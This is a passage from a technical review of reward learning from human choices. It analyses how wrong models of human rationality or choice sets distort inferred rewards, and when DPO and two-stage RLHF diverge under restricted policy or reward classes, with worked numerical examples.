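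In the paper's example, an action is a number between 0 and 1 with reward $a^\theta(1-a)^{1-\theta}$, so people with $\theta$ near 0 prefer low numbers and people with $\theta$ near 1 prefer high ones. The learner assumes that people choose with probability density proportional to $e^{\text{reward}}$. The real person does too, except that if their $\theta$ is below 0.001, they are a billion times more likely to choose within a tiny window around one particular number than the learner assumes.

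Put that window at 0.99, with a width of $10^{-12}$. The KL error is then only 0.012 nats. But a learner that sees the single choice 0.99 infers a $\theta$ near 1, when the truth is near 0. (These figures are own arithmetic. Hong and colleagues put the window at exactly 1, where the reward is zero for every $\theta$, so the example needs a slightly lower number.)

The person in this example chooses inside the window only about 6 times in 10,000. The construction works because the dataset happens to consist of that rare choice, and Hong and colleagues call it adversarial and unlikely in practice. With unlimited data, the person's other choices would bring the estimate back towards 0. The theorem therefore shows that particular datasets can mislead, but it doesn't describe what learning converges to. The short-sighted person is a worse case for convergence, since their error recurs in every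 choice.

### When a better choice model guarantees a better reward

The positive theorem assumes that the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downward everywhere by at least some amount $c > 0$. This property is *strong log-concavity*. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data determine $\theta^*$ uniquely. They then state the bound

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big],$$

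where the average on the right is over the states that the person visits.

For unlimited data, the bound has a short proof. Let $L(\theta)$ be the assumed model's expected log loss on the person's choices. Since $L$ curves upward by at least $c$ and has its minimum at $\tilde\theta$,

$$L(\theta^*) \ge L(\tilde\theta) + \frac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2.$$

The two losses contain the same entropy, which cancels. The KL divergence at $\tilde\theta$ cannot be negative, so dropping it leaves the bound. The derivation given here needs log-concavity only from the assumed model, and only on average over the data, whereas the published proof also requires it of the person. The last step of the published proof also treats a term as a KL divergence, even though the term is averaged over choices made under a different reward.

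Hong and colleagues describe the relation as linear, but it is the *squared* reward error that is linear in the KL error. To halve the distance in the bound, a developer has to cut the KL error to a quarter. In the snack-and-meal case, if $v$ lies between 0 and 4, then $c$ is about 0.059 (own arithmetic):

| Weight the person keeps per step | KL error of the choice model | Bound on the error in $v$ | Actual error in $v$ |
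|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.015 nats | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 nats | 4.74 | 3.31 |

The second bound is larger than the whole range of $v$, so it guarantees nothing.

The paper also bounds the KL error itself when people have false beliefs about what actions do or discount the future too heavily. These bounds show that the error goes to zero as the bias does, but they are too loose to give useful numerical estimates. With five actions, rewards up to 3, an assumed discount rate of 0.98 and a real one of 0.97, the bound is 500 nats. A model that assigns equal probability to all five actions has a KL error of at most 1.6 nats (own arithmetic).

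Log-concavity implies that as a reward parameter rises, an action that has become less attractive cannot become more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where going up is best if $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Such cases should be common in tasks that involve planning, because the value of an action is the value of the best plan that follows it. If the reward is linear in $\theta$, that value is a maximum of linear functions, which is convex. When people compare two finished responses, there is nothing left to plan, so a linear reward with Bradley–Terry choices does give a concave log-likelihood. The constant $c$ is then positive if the parameters are bounded and the comparisons vary every feature. There is no general reason to expect log-concavity in the weights of a neural network.

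Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the paper, said in *Optimized Misalignment*, a 2023 talk at an alignment workshop, that the condition "probably is not true of human behavior, but almost". By the derivation above, it matters more whether the condition is true of the developer's model, which the developer can check.

The experiments support the hopeful view for a few natural biases, since small KL errors came with small reward errors in every test. In three small gridworlds, a simulated person could walk to a distant goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and moves went astray 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated that risk and others were short-sighted. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the learner had to infer the landing pad's position from pilots who misjudged the engines or had not finished training.

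Hong and colleagues also collected Lunar Lander flights from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these flights and treated it as the true human. As they moved the assumed model from a near-optimal pilot towards this policy, the reward error fell. But the series ends at the correct model by construction. Every experiment also had only one unknown reward parameter, so the results are weak evidence about errors spread over thousands of features.

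### Wrong beliefs about a person's options

A choice model also has to specify which options the person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they never noticed the cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

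The inferred reward can even be the opposite of the true one. Suppose that someone wants to avoid lava, but the only routes they know cross 5 or 6 squares of it, so they take the route with 5. The robot believes that their options crossed 5, 2 or 0 squares. If $w$ is the value of a lava square, the log-likelihood of the choice is

$$5w - \log\big(e^{5w}+e^{2w}+1\big),$$

which increases with $w$ without end. By the robot's account, the person chose the most lava on offer, so they must love it. If the robot had also included the route with 6 squares, the estimate would have stopped at $w \approx 0.41$, which still has the wrong sign but is no longer unlimited (own arithmetic).

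Freedman and colleagues measured the effect in four simulated gridworlds. *Regret* is how much less true reward the robot gets than a robot that knows the person's real options, so it is negative when being wrong about those options happens to help. Each row averages 24 runs.

| Error in the robot's list of options | Could the person choose the best option on either list? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
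| Omits some real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds unreal options | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | 0.00 |
| Adds unreal options | No | 0.23 |
| Does both | No | 2.06 |

The first two figures differ only in sign because swapping the two lists reverses the sign of the regret. In the last row, the person's choice can be the worst item on the robot's list, as in the lava example, and the robot then learns the reverse of the truth. The average regret in that row is uncertain because one run, with a regret of 24.7, accounts for half the total (own arithmetic). The median regret was zero in every row.

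Freedman and colleagues suggest that a developer in doubt should assume too many options rather than too few. A list of everything the person could have done will usually include something worse than what they chose, which limits how far the estimate can go in the wrong direction. Assuming too many options is safer, but it can still lead to bad choices. The shopper's robot made this error, as did a robot in another of their tests, where the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The second robot's regret was 0.67.

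### Modelling irrational people correctly

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared learners that knew how a simulated person was irrational with learners that assumed ordinary noisy rationality. The simulated biases included short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and the belief that one can control chance. The paper scored each learner by its log loss on the true reward.

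A learner that assumed noisy rationality often did worse than if it had kept its prior and ignored the behaviour. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength usually did much better. Even using the wrong model of short-sightedness, such as a fixed planning horizon instead of heavy discounting, was better than not modelling it.

A correctly modelled irrational person often revealed more about their reward than a perfectly rational one. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all of them, so the learner's log loss was 1.38 nats, about the same as a random guess (1.39). A driver who planned only three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if their reward gave enough weight to speed, and the log loss fell to 0.69. Short-sightedness misled the learner in the snack-and-meal case, but it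 is useful evidence when the learner models it correctly.

The simulations gave the learner the right bias, but in practice a developer has to find it. Developers cannot separate a person's values from their errors by observing behaviour unless they make further assumptions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review attempts to build more realistic choice models by hand or learn them from data, and conclude that outside very narrow domains no model will be completely free of error.

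### Which errors a method tolerates

Skalse and Abate have worked out which errors in the assumed choice model are harmless in inverse reinforcement learning. An error is harmless if every reward consistent with the observed behaviour is close enough to the true one. Their 2022 paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studies three common choice models, assuming unlimited data.

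- *Optimality* assumes that the person always acts optimally. This model tolerates no error at all.
- *Boltzmann rationality* makes an action likelier the higher its long-run value, with a temperature that sets the noise. If the learned reward only has to lead to the same optimal behaviour as the true one, the person may choose in any way that gives every action some chance and makes the best actions the likeliest. If it has to rank all policies correctly, the only error allowed is a wrong temperature.
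- *Maximum causal entropy* assumes that the person trades reward against randomness over the whole course of action. If the ranking of all policies has to be right, only the weight on randomness may be wrong.

The snack-and-meal learner fails under the weaker requirement because the short-sighted person is more likely to choose the snack. None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or wrong beliefs about the effects of actions.

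The 2022 results require an exact match, so they don't show whether a slightly wrong model does only a little harm. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 (same ranking of policies) to 1 (opposite ranking), where 0.5 means unrelated. For Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, the learned reward is guaranteed to be within $\varepsilon$ of the person's true reward if and only if the person behaves as the assumed model would for some reward within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. If the assumed discount rate is even slightly wrong, the method cannot guarantee any distance below 0.5.

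Assuming a slightly wrong discount factor can badly distort the learned reward. Suppose making a loan means giving up 1,000 points now and getting back 1,111.1 one step later. The loan has a net value of zero to someone with a discount factor of 0.90, and about 11 points to someone with a factor of 0.91. A learner that assumes 0.90 sees the second person make the loan eagerly and wrongly infers that the loan itself carries 11 points of extra reward. If everything else at stake is worth a point or two, this error determines what the learned reward favours (own arithmetic).

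Hong and colleagues avoid this case by assuming bounded rewards. Skalse and Abate also object that the data rarely determine a unique reward, that log-concavity is "rather opaque", and that the distance between two rewards can be a poor guide to how differently they rank policies. Doubling a reward doesn't change how it ranks policies, but may move it far from the original. A tiny reward and its negative are close together, even though they rank policies in opposite order.

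Their own scale has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't measure how much is at stake. They prove that, for any continuous choice model, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can correspond to an almost opposite reward. This can happen when the person barely cares which option they get. Someone who values A 0.001 points above B chooses it 50.025% of the time, so a shift of 0.05 percentage points reverses the inferred ranking, and acting on that reversed ranking loses the person 0.001 points (own arithmetic).

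Skalse and Abate note that a narrower reward class might exclude the damaging cases, such as the loan. But the narrower class must still contain the true reward. Their definition of tolerance also requires some reward in the class to reproduce the person's behaviour exactly, so realizability is an assumption even in the theory of wrong choice models.

### Comparisons of language-model responses

None of these experiments involved a language model, but language-model training uses the same kind of choice model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the usual reward-model loss as maximum likelihood for a binary logit, which is what economists call this choice model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (October 2026) still presents Bradley–Terry as the way to learn rewards from comparisons.

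Some of the problems above disappear when an annotator compares two finished responses to one prompt, because there are no later steps to discount and both options are on the screen. The annotator may still miss something in them, as the shopper missed the cheaper peanuts.

Suppose that annotators skim, and so favour the longer response as if it were worth 0.5 points more than it is. They choose $y$ over $y'$ with probability

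$$\sigma\big(r^*(y)-r^*(y') + 0.5\,[\ell(y)-\ell(y')]\big),$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for a long response and 0 for a short one. If the reward model can represent length, training converges to $r^* + 0.5\,\ell$, up to an offset for each prompt. This reward fits the comparisons perfectly, and DPO learns it too if the policy class can express it. Given two equally good responses that the reference policy produces equally often, a policy trained with $\beta = 0.1$ gives the longer one 99.3% of the time. A reward model that contained $r^*$ but could not represent length separately would have absorbed less of the bias, or none (own arithmetic).

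A wrong temperature is the only error that Boltzmann rationality fully tolerates, but it still affects a policy trained with a KL penalty. If annotators choose twice as consistently as the model assumes, the learned reward is twice the true one. The ranking of responses stays correct, but the policy moves as far from the reference as it would with half the intended $\beta$. In the first section's example of one accurate and one inaccurate answer, the accurate answer's probability would rise to 88% instead of the intended 73% (own arithmetic).

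## When the ideal policy is outside the policy class

A developer can know the true reward exactly and still not get the ideal policy, because the network may be unable to represent that policy. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt and response, so a change that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others. When the policy class excludes the ideal policy, DPO and two-stage RLHF generally reach different policies from the same comparisons.

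RLHF and DPO give the same policy when the policy class is unrestricted and the comparisons cover the possible responses. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* adds that every RLHF solution is also a solution of the DPO loss, but the DPO loss can have others, so the two methods can differ when coverage is limited. The cases below have full coverage, so the methods differ only because the policy class is restricted.

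### The point each method reaches

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference policy. In terms of the ideal policy $\pi^*$, the first section's formula for this objective is

$$J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

This holds for every policy, so it also holds inside a restricted class $\Pi$. The first term is the same for all policies. If the reward model is exact, two-stage RLHF therefore returns

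$$\pi_{\text{RLHF}} = \arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

with the trained policy as the first argument. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove this for models that write one token at a time, with the divergence taken over whole responses.

DPO minimises a different divergence. Let $n_{x,y,y'}$ be the number of comparisons of $y$ with $y'$ for prompt $x$. By the projection result for Bradley–Terry training, DPO settles on the implicit reward

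$$\hat r_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\min_{\hat r}\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(\sigma\big(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y')\big)\Big),$$

where $\hat r$ ranges over the implicit rewards of policies in $\Pi$. This is Proposition 1 of Gopalan and colleagues, who assume that people choose by the Bradley–Terry model. The truth is now the first argument, and the pair counts are the weights.

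The gradients show what each method is balancing. Write $\Delta$ for the difference between two responses $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, derive

$$\nabla J = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(\Delta r^* - \Delta\hat r_\theta)\,\nabla\Delta\log\pi_\theta\big],$$

while a step down the DPO loss follows

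$$-\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\text{data}}\big[(\sigma(\Delta r^*) - \sigma(\Delta\hat r_\theta))\,\nabla\Delta\log\pi_\theta\big].$$

RLHF balances errors in reward gaps over pairs of responses that the trained policy would produce, while DPO balances errors in win rates over the pairs in the dataset. The weight on each pair matters only if the policy class excludes the ideal policy, because some errors must then remain.

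### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues give an example small enough to solve by hand. There is one prompt with three possible responses, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy gives each a third of the probability, $\beta = 1$, and the policy class has a single parameter:

$$\pi_\theta \propto \big(e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1\big).$$

Raising $\theta$ moves probability towards the first response and away from the second. The implicit rewards of the three responses are $\theta$, $-\theta$ and 0, up to a shared offset. To match the true rewards, $\theta$ would have to be 1 for the first response and −2 for the second, so the ideal policy is outside the policy class.

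Setting the derivative of the DPO loss to zero gives

$$2n_{12}\big[\sigma(2\theta)-\sigma(-1)\big] + n_{13}\big[\sigma(\theta)-\sigma(1)\big] + n_{23}\big[\sigma(\theta)-\sigma(-2)\big] = 0.$$

With equal counts, this is the earlier problem about short, medium and long answers with every reward's sign reversed, so $\theta\approx-0.43$. DPO raises the probability of the best response to 48% and the expected reward from 1 to 1.17.

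Now suppose the data contain ten times as many comparisons between the first and third responses as between either of the other pairs. The condition becomes $2\sigma(2\theta)+11\sigma(\theta)=7.97$, which gives $\theta\approx0.40$. The probability of the best response falls from 33% to 21%, making it the least likely of the three. The expected reward is 0.90, lower than before training.

People choose the first response over the third 73% of the time, and the policy would need $\theta=1$ to reproduce that rate. Moving $\theta$ towards 1 lowers the second response's probability, but few comparisons include that response, so this adds little to the loss. The sign of $\theta$ changes once the first–third pair is about 3.6 times as common as each of the other pairs (own arithmetic).

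For RLHF with the true reward, let $\phi=(1,-1,0)$ be the feature that $\theta$ multiplies. At the optimum,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\theta}(r^*,\phi) = \beta\,\theta\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\theta}(\phi).$$

At $\theta=-1$ the covariance is −0.423 and the variance 0.424, so the solution is very close to −1. The pair counts don't appear in this equation.

| Policy | $\theta$ | Probabilities of the three responses | Expected true reward | KL(policy ‖ ideal) |
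|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| DPO, first–third pair ten times as common | 0.40 | 47%, 21%, 32% | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 21%, 48%, 31% | 1.17 | 0.20 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1.0 | 9%, 66%, 25% | 1.42 | 0.15 |
| Ideal policy, outside the class | – | 24%, 67%, 9% | 1.58 | 0 |

The values of $\theta$, the probabilities and the rewards in the two DPO rows agree with those that Gopalan and colleagues report. The RLHF row, the ideal policy and the last column come from this report's own calculations.

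In the unbalanced case, DPO ends below the reference policy even though the calculation assumes unlimited labels and an exact optimiser, and every pair appears in the data. The reference policy gives every response a third of the probability, so no policy can make any response more than three times as likely as it is under the reference. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that this form of coverage, which earlier work had called necessary for DPO, is not sufficient. They also tried two variants: IPO, which replaces the log loss with a squared error, and DPOP, which penalises the policy for making chosen responses less likely. On the unbalanced counts, both ended at an expected reward of 0.97, also below the reference.

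A weaker KL penalty increases the difference between DPO and RLHF. In this class, the counts fix the product $\beta\theta$, so DPO's $\theta$ is $0.40/\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, the DPO policy gives the first response 98% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.98. RLHF with the true reward almost always gives the second response, for a reward of 2.00 (own arithmetic).

### Why exact-reward RLHF cannot fall below the reference

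The reference policy is itself a member of the class, and its KL penalty is zero, so $J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is just its average true reward. RLHF returns the policy with the highest $J$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{RLHF}}}[r^*] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r^*] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

In the example, the left side is 1.42 and the right side is 1.26 (own arithmetic). The argument holds for any policy class, however small, that contains the reference policy. It also holds for an imperfect optimiser, as long as the final policy's $J$ is at least as high as the reference policy's. DPO has no such lower bound, because a policy can predict the comparisons better than the reference policy does and still earn less reward.

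If the reward model is $\hat r$ instead of $r^*$, the floor applies to $\hat r$. For the true reward, the same steps give

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r^*] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r^*] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r-r^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r-r^*]\Big).$$

The bracketed term is positive when the reward model overrates the responses that training makes more common, and the trained policy can then have a lower average true reward than the reference. In the first section, training on the detail-only reward cut the average true reward from 1.50 to 1.16, even though the policy could be any distribution.

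In the three-response example, RLHF ends below the reference exactly when the fitted reward ranks the first response above the second. With unlimited data, a reward model with a free score for each response recovers the true rewards whatever the counts, so this never happens. But with Gopalan and colleagues' 60 comparisons, split 50, 5 and 5, the fitted gap between the first two responses has a standard error of about 0.8 against a true gap of 1, so the fit ranks them in the wrong order roughly one time in nine. And if the reward model can express only scores of the form $(w,-w,0)$, the fit gives $w=0.40$ and RLHF returns the same harmful policy as DPO (own arithmetic). RLHF does better in the table because its reward model can express rewards that the policy class cannot.

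### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose to repair DPO without training a separate reward model. Their method, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset $\delta(x,y)$ to the implicit reward of each response in the data, and fits the policy and the offsets together:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) + \delta(x,y).$$

Free offsets could explain any comparisons by themselves and leave nothing for the policy to learn. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets for which

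$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big] = 0.$$

If an offset that satisfies this condition were used as the reward, there would be no reason to move the parameters away from the reference policy in any direction. The offset can absorb the part of the true reward that the policy cannot act on. The developer discards the offsets after training.

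In the three-response example, the condition requires the first two offsets to be equal. With $c$ as their shared value and the third offset set to zero, fitting the true rewards requires $\theta+c=1$ and $-\theta+c=2$, so $c=1.5$ and $\theta=-0.5$. These values fit every win rate exactly, so the pair counts no longer affect the fit, and the expected reward is 1.20 with either set of counts.

This is an improvement on 0.90 and on 1.17, but RLHF with the true reward would go twice as far, to $\theta\approx-1$. The difference arises because the condition on the offsets uses gradients at the reference policy. Near that policy, the RLHF optimum is approximately

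$$\theta_0 + \frac{1}{\beta}F^{-1}g,$$

where $\theta_0$ are the reference policy's parameters, $g$ is the gradient of the average true reward there, and $F$ is the covariance matrix of $\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the example $g=-1/3$ and $F=2/3$, which gives $-0.5/\beta$. AuxDPO finds this approximation, and Gopalan and colleagues prove that for large enough $\beta$ it is as close as desired to the true RLHF optimum.

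A large $\beta$ also keeps the policy close to where it started, so the guarantee is strongest when training changes the policy least. At $\beta=10$, AuxDPO and RLHF nearly agree ($\theta=-0.050$ and $-0.053$), but the expected reward rises only from 1.00 to 1.02 (own arithmetic).

Gopalan and colleagues trained three language models with DPO and AuxDPO, either on 80% of a benchmark's own data or on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The benchmarks were MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and RewardBench 2, a set of preference pairs. They measured accuracy as how often a model scored the chosen response above the rejected one. The figures are percentage changes in accuracy relative to the model before this training, with DPO first and AuxDPO second.

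| Model | MMLU-Pro, own data | MMLU-Pro, UltraFeedback | RewardBench 2, own data | RewardBench 2, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 → 63 | 8 → 14 | 56 → 67 | 14 → 32 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40 → 46 | 6 → 13 | 77 → 86 | 14 → 43 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 53 → 62 | 11 → 22 | 55 → 65 | −8 → 18 |

AuxDPO did better than DPO in all twelve comparisons, although IPO beat both in one of them. A second test scored the answers that Llama 3.1 8B generated to MMLU-Pro questions. The model got 25% right before training on UltraFeedback, 27% after training with DPO, and 39% after training with AuxDPO.

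These are large gains, and the method also had a significant advantage over DPO when only a small adapter or the last block of the network was trainable, where misspecification should be worst. But the experiments don't include two-stage RLHF, so they don't show that AuxDPO reaches the RLHF policy. The large-model runs also couldn't impose the condition exactly. They used a penalty on each batch of data, and a batch contains far fewer responses than the model has parameters. The gradients for those responses are then almost certainly linearly independent, so only zero offsets meet the condition on the batch (own inference). Gopalan and colleagues add a term that keeps the offsets from vanishing, so the version that worked in practice differs noticeably from the one in the proof.

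### Which class is too small

In the three-response example, the policy class was too small and the reward model was exact. Shi and colleagues analyse the other combinations. They assume that there are unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons between responses drawn from the reference policy, and that every loss is optimised exactly. They compare policies by $J$, the average true reward minus the KL penalty.

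| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the ideal policy** | Both methods find it | DPO finds it; RLHF can do worse |
| **Policy class does not** | RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO can do worse | Equal if the two classes match; otherwise either can win |

Their examples use the same one-parameter family of policies with true rewards $R$, $R$ and 0. Suppose first that only the policy is restricted. DPO then stays at the reference policy for every $R$ and $\beta$. In its comparisons, the first two responses both beat the third, but $\theta$ can raise one of them above the third only by pushing the other below it, so the two effects cancel. RLHF with the true reward gains from moving $\theta$ in either direction, because both directions take probability from the third response, and the gain exceeds the KL penalty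 once $R$ is above $3\beta$. With $R=12$, $\beta=1$ and $\theta$ restricted to $[-2, 2]$, RLHF reaches $J=9.93$ and DPO stays at 8.00 (own arithmetic).

If the policy can instead be any distribution, but the reward model must score the third response halfway between the other two, the same conflict makes the reward model learn a constant. RLHF then leaves the reference policy unchanged, at $J=8.00$. DPO, which had this flaw when the policy was restricted, now finds the ideal policy, with $J=11.59$ (own arithmetic).

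When the reward class consists of exactly the policies' implicit rewards, RLHF and DPO learn the same reward, as in the first section's one-feature case. The policy class contains the ideal policy for that reward by construction, so RLHF's policy stage adds no further error. Both methods therefore produce the same policy, even if it is wrong. Swamy and colleagues had proved an equivalence of this kind, but their version with a reference policy assumes that the policy class contains DPO's unrestricted solution.

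If both classes are too small and they differ, a worse reward model can produce a better policy. In one construction, the true rewards are 1, 1 and 0, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the reward class contains only one function, which wrongly scores the responses 0.1, −0.1 and 0. This function predicts the comparisons worse than the constant reward that DPO learns, but the policy it induces happens to take probability from the third response. RLHF therefore ends with $J=0.729$, against 0.667 for DPO. A developer who compared the two by held-out log loss would choose the worse policy. The gradient formula suggests a better criterion, the squared error in reward gaps over pairs that the trained policy produces, but computing it requires the true reward.

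In another construction, a larger reward class makes RLHF worse than DPO, by about 0.000005 in $J$ (my calculation). These propositions show that either method can outperform the other, but not how large the difference usually is.

Shi and colleagues tested the pattern with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter language model, on prompts from a safety dataset. They used an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of the network. To weaken the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online (on-policy) DPO when only the policy was weak. Online DPO did better when the reward model was weak, whether or not the policy was also weak. In the runs with a strong reward model, RLHF used the true reward itself, so the experiment doesn't measure any loss in performance from learning the reward from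 comparisons.

### Why fresh comparisons need not close the gap

One difference between the two gradients is that DPO uses pairs from a fixed dataset and RLHF uses pairs from the current policy. Online DPO removes this difference, but the sigmoid remains. A method of choosing pairs called PILAF goes further. It samples a pair of responses with probability proportional to

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y)\,\pi_\theta(y')}{\sigma'(\Delta\hat r_\theta)},$$

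which favours pairs whose outcome the policy predicts with confidence. The reason for this choice is the approximation

$$\sigma(\Delta r^*)-\sigma(\Delta\hat r_\theta) \;\approx\; \sigma'(\Delta\hat r_\theta)\,\big(\Delta r^*-\Delta\hat r_\theta\big).$$

The slope $\sigma'$ cancels against the sampling weights, and the DPO gradient turns into the RLHF gradient up to a factor.

The approximation is accurate only if the fitted reward gaps are close to the true ones, and in a misspecified class they may never be. In the example with rewards 12, 12 and 0, the fitted gap between the first and third responses at $\theta=2$ is 2, while the true gap is 12. The right side of the approximation is then 1.05, but the left side is only 0.12, because the policy already predicts an 88% win rate and no win rate can exceed 100% (own arithmetic). DPO's update therefore reflects only a small part of the error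 that drives RLHF's update. Shi and colleagues prove that in this example online DPO with PILAF sampling returns to the uniform reference policy from any starting point in the class. Its final $J$ is 8.00, the same as ordinary DPO's.

Fresh comparisons can still help in other cases. If the rewards are changed to 24, 12 and 0, and the reward model and the policy share the same restricted class, RLHF and ordinary DPO both settle at $\theta\approx0.76$, with $J\approx15.6$. Online DPO, with both responses drawn from the current policy, moves to the limit of $\theta=2$, where $J\approx20.3$ (own arithmetic from their construction). RLHF does worse here than online DPO because it fits its reward model only once, on the reference policy's responses. A developer could also refit the reward model on new responses. A later section covers how the error behaves over several such rounds.

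### Which case a language model is in

Shi and colleagues argue that the policy class is usually the one under more strain. A reward model scores a finished response. A policy has to choose each token before the rest exists, and the ideal probability of the next token $a$ after a partial response $h$ is

$$\pi^*(a\mid h) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{continuations}\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r^*/\beta}\big].$$

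The expectation is over every way the reference policy might complete the response after that token. Suppose a correct solution earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. After one opening word the reference policy would finish correctly half the time, and after another a tenth of the time. At $\beta=0.1$, the ideal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of choosing the first word over the second by about 5 (my arithmetic). To represent the ideal policy, the network must encode how likely the reference policy is to succeed from each point, while the reward model only has to recognise a correct solution.

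The reward class can also be smaller than the policy class. OpenAI's InstructGPT combined a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy, and Shi and colleagues cite this as a clear disparity in what the two could represent. Which column of their table applies to a given system is an empirical question.

Two-stage methods, which fit a reward model and then train the policy on fresh samples, have done better than purely offline methods in academic, industrial and open-source evaluations. Swamy and colleagues ask why, given that the reward model usually has the same architecture as the policy. If the classes match, the two approaches should do equally well, and a reward model cannot add information that the preference comparisons did not contain. After experiments on summarisation, they favour the explanation that a simple rule for judging responses takes fewer comparisons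 to learn than a policy for writing them, even when one architecture could represent either. On this account, the policy stage then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. They present this as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

Shi and colleagues construct a case where RLHF outperforms DPO without any misspecification. Responses have two tokens, and only $k$ of $d$ features of the first token affect the reward. Because of this sparsity, the reward model's squared error can fall like $k\log d/n$. The ideal policy depends on all $d$ features, because it combines the reward with the reference policy, and no estimator of it can achieve an error below about $d/n$. With $k=10$ and $d=1{,}000$, and ignoring constants, the two rates are $69/n$ and $1{,}000/n$ (own arithmetic). The faster rate requires an estimator that generally takes a lot of computation.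 For a practical estimator, the bound falls only with the square root of $k\log d/n$. RLHF outperforming DPO in an experiment therefore does not show that the policy class was too small.

### Whether a smaller penalty rescues DPO

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, reach a conclusion more favourable to DPO. They study rewards that are linear in known features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in features, and measure how far the average true reward falls short of the maximum, with no KL penalty. When the true reward is not linear, their bound for RLHF gains a term proportional to the error of the best linear fit. Their bound for DPO gains instead

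$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\bar\theta}\,\big\|\,\pi^*\big),$$

where $\pi_{\bar\theta}$ is the best policy in the class for the regularised objective. They conclude that RLHF has a constant extra error, whereas DPO can reduce its own by lowering $\beta$.

However, the ideal policy also changes with $\beta$. By the formula for $J$ at the start of this section, the extra term equals $J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\bar\theta})$, so it shrinks as $\beta$ falls only if the KL divergence grows more slowly than $1/\beta$. In the earlier one-parameter family, with true rewards 0, 0 and 1 and equal pair counts, no policy gives the third response more than a third of the probability. The best member is the uniform policy, and DPO finds it. The extra term is 0.12 at $\beta=1$, rises to 0.56 at $\beta=0.1$, and approaches 2/3 as $\beta$ goes to zero. The policy's average true reward is 2/3 below the maximum at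 every $\beta$ (own arithmetic).

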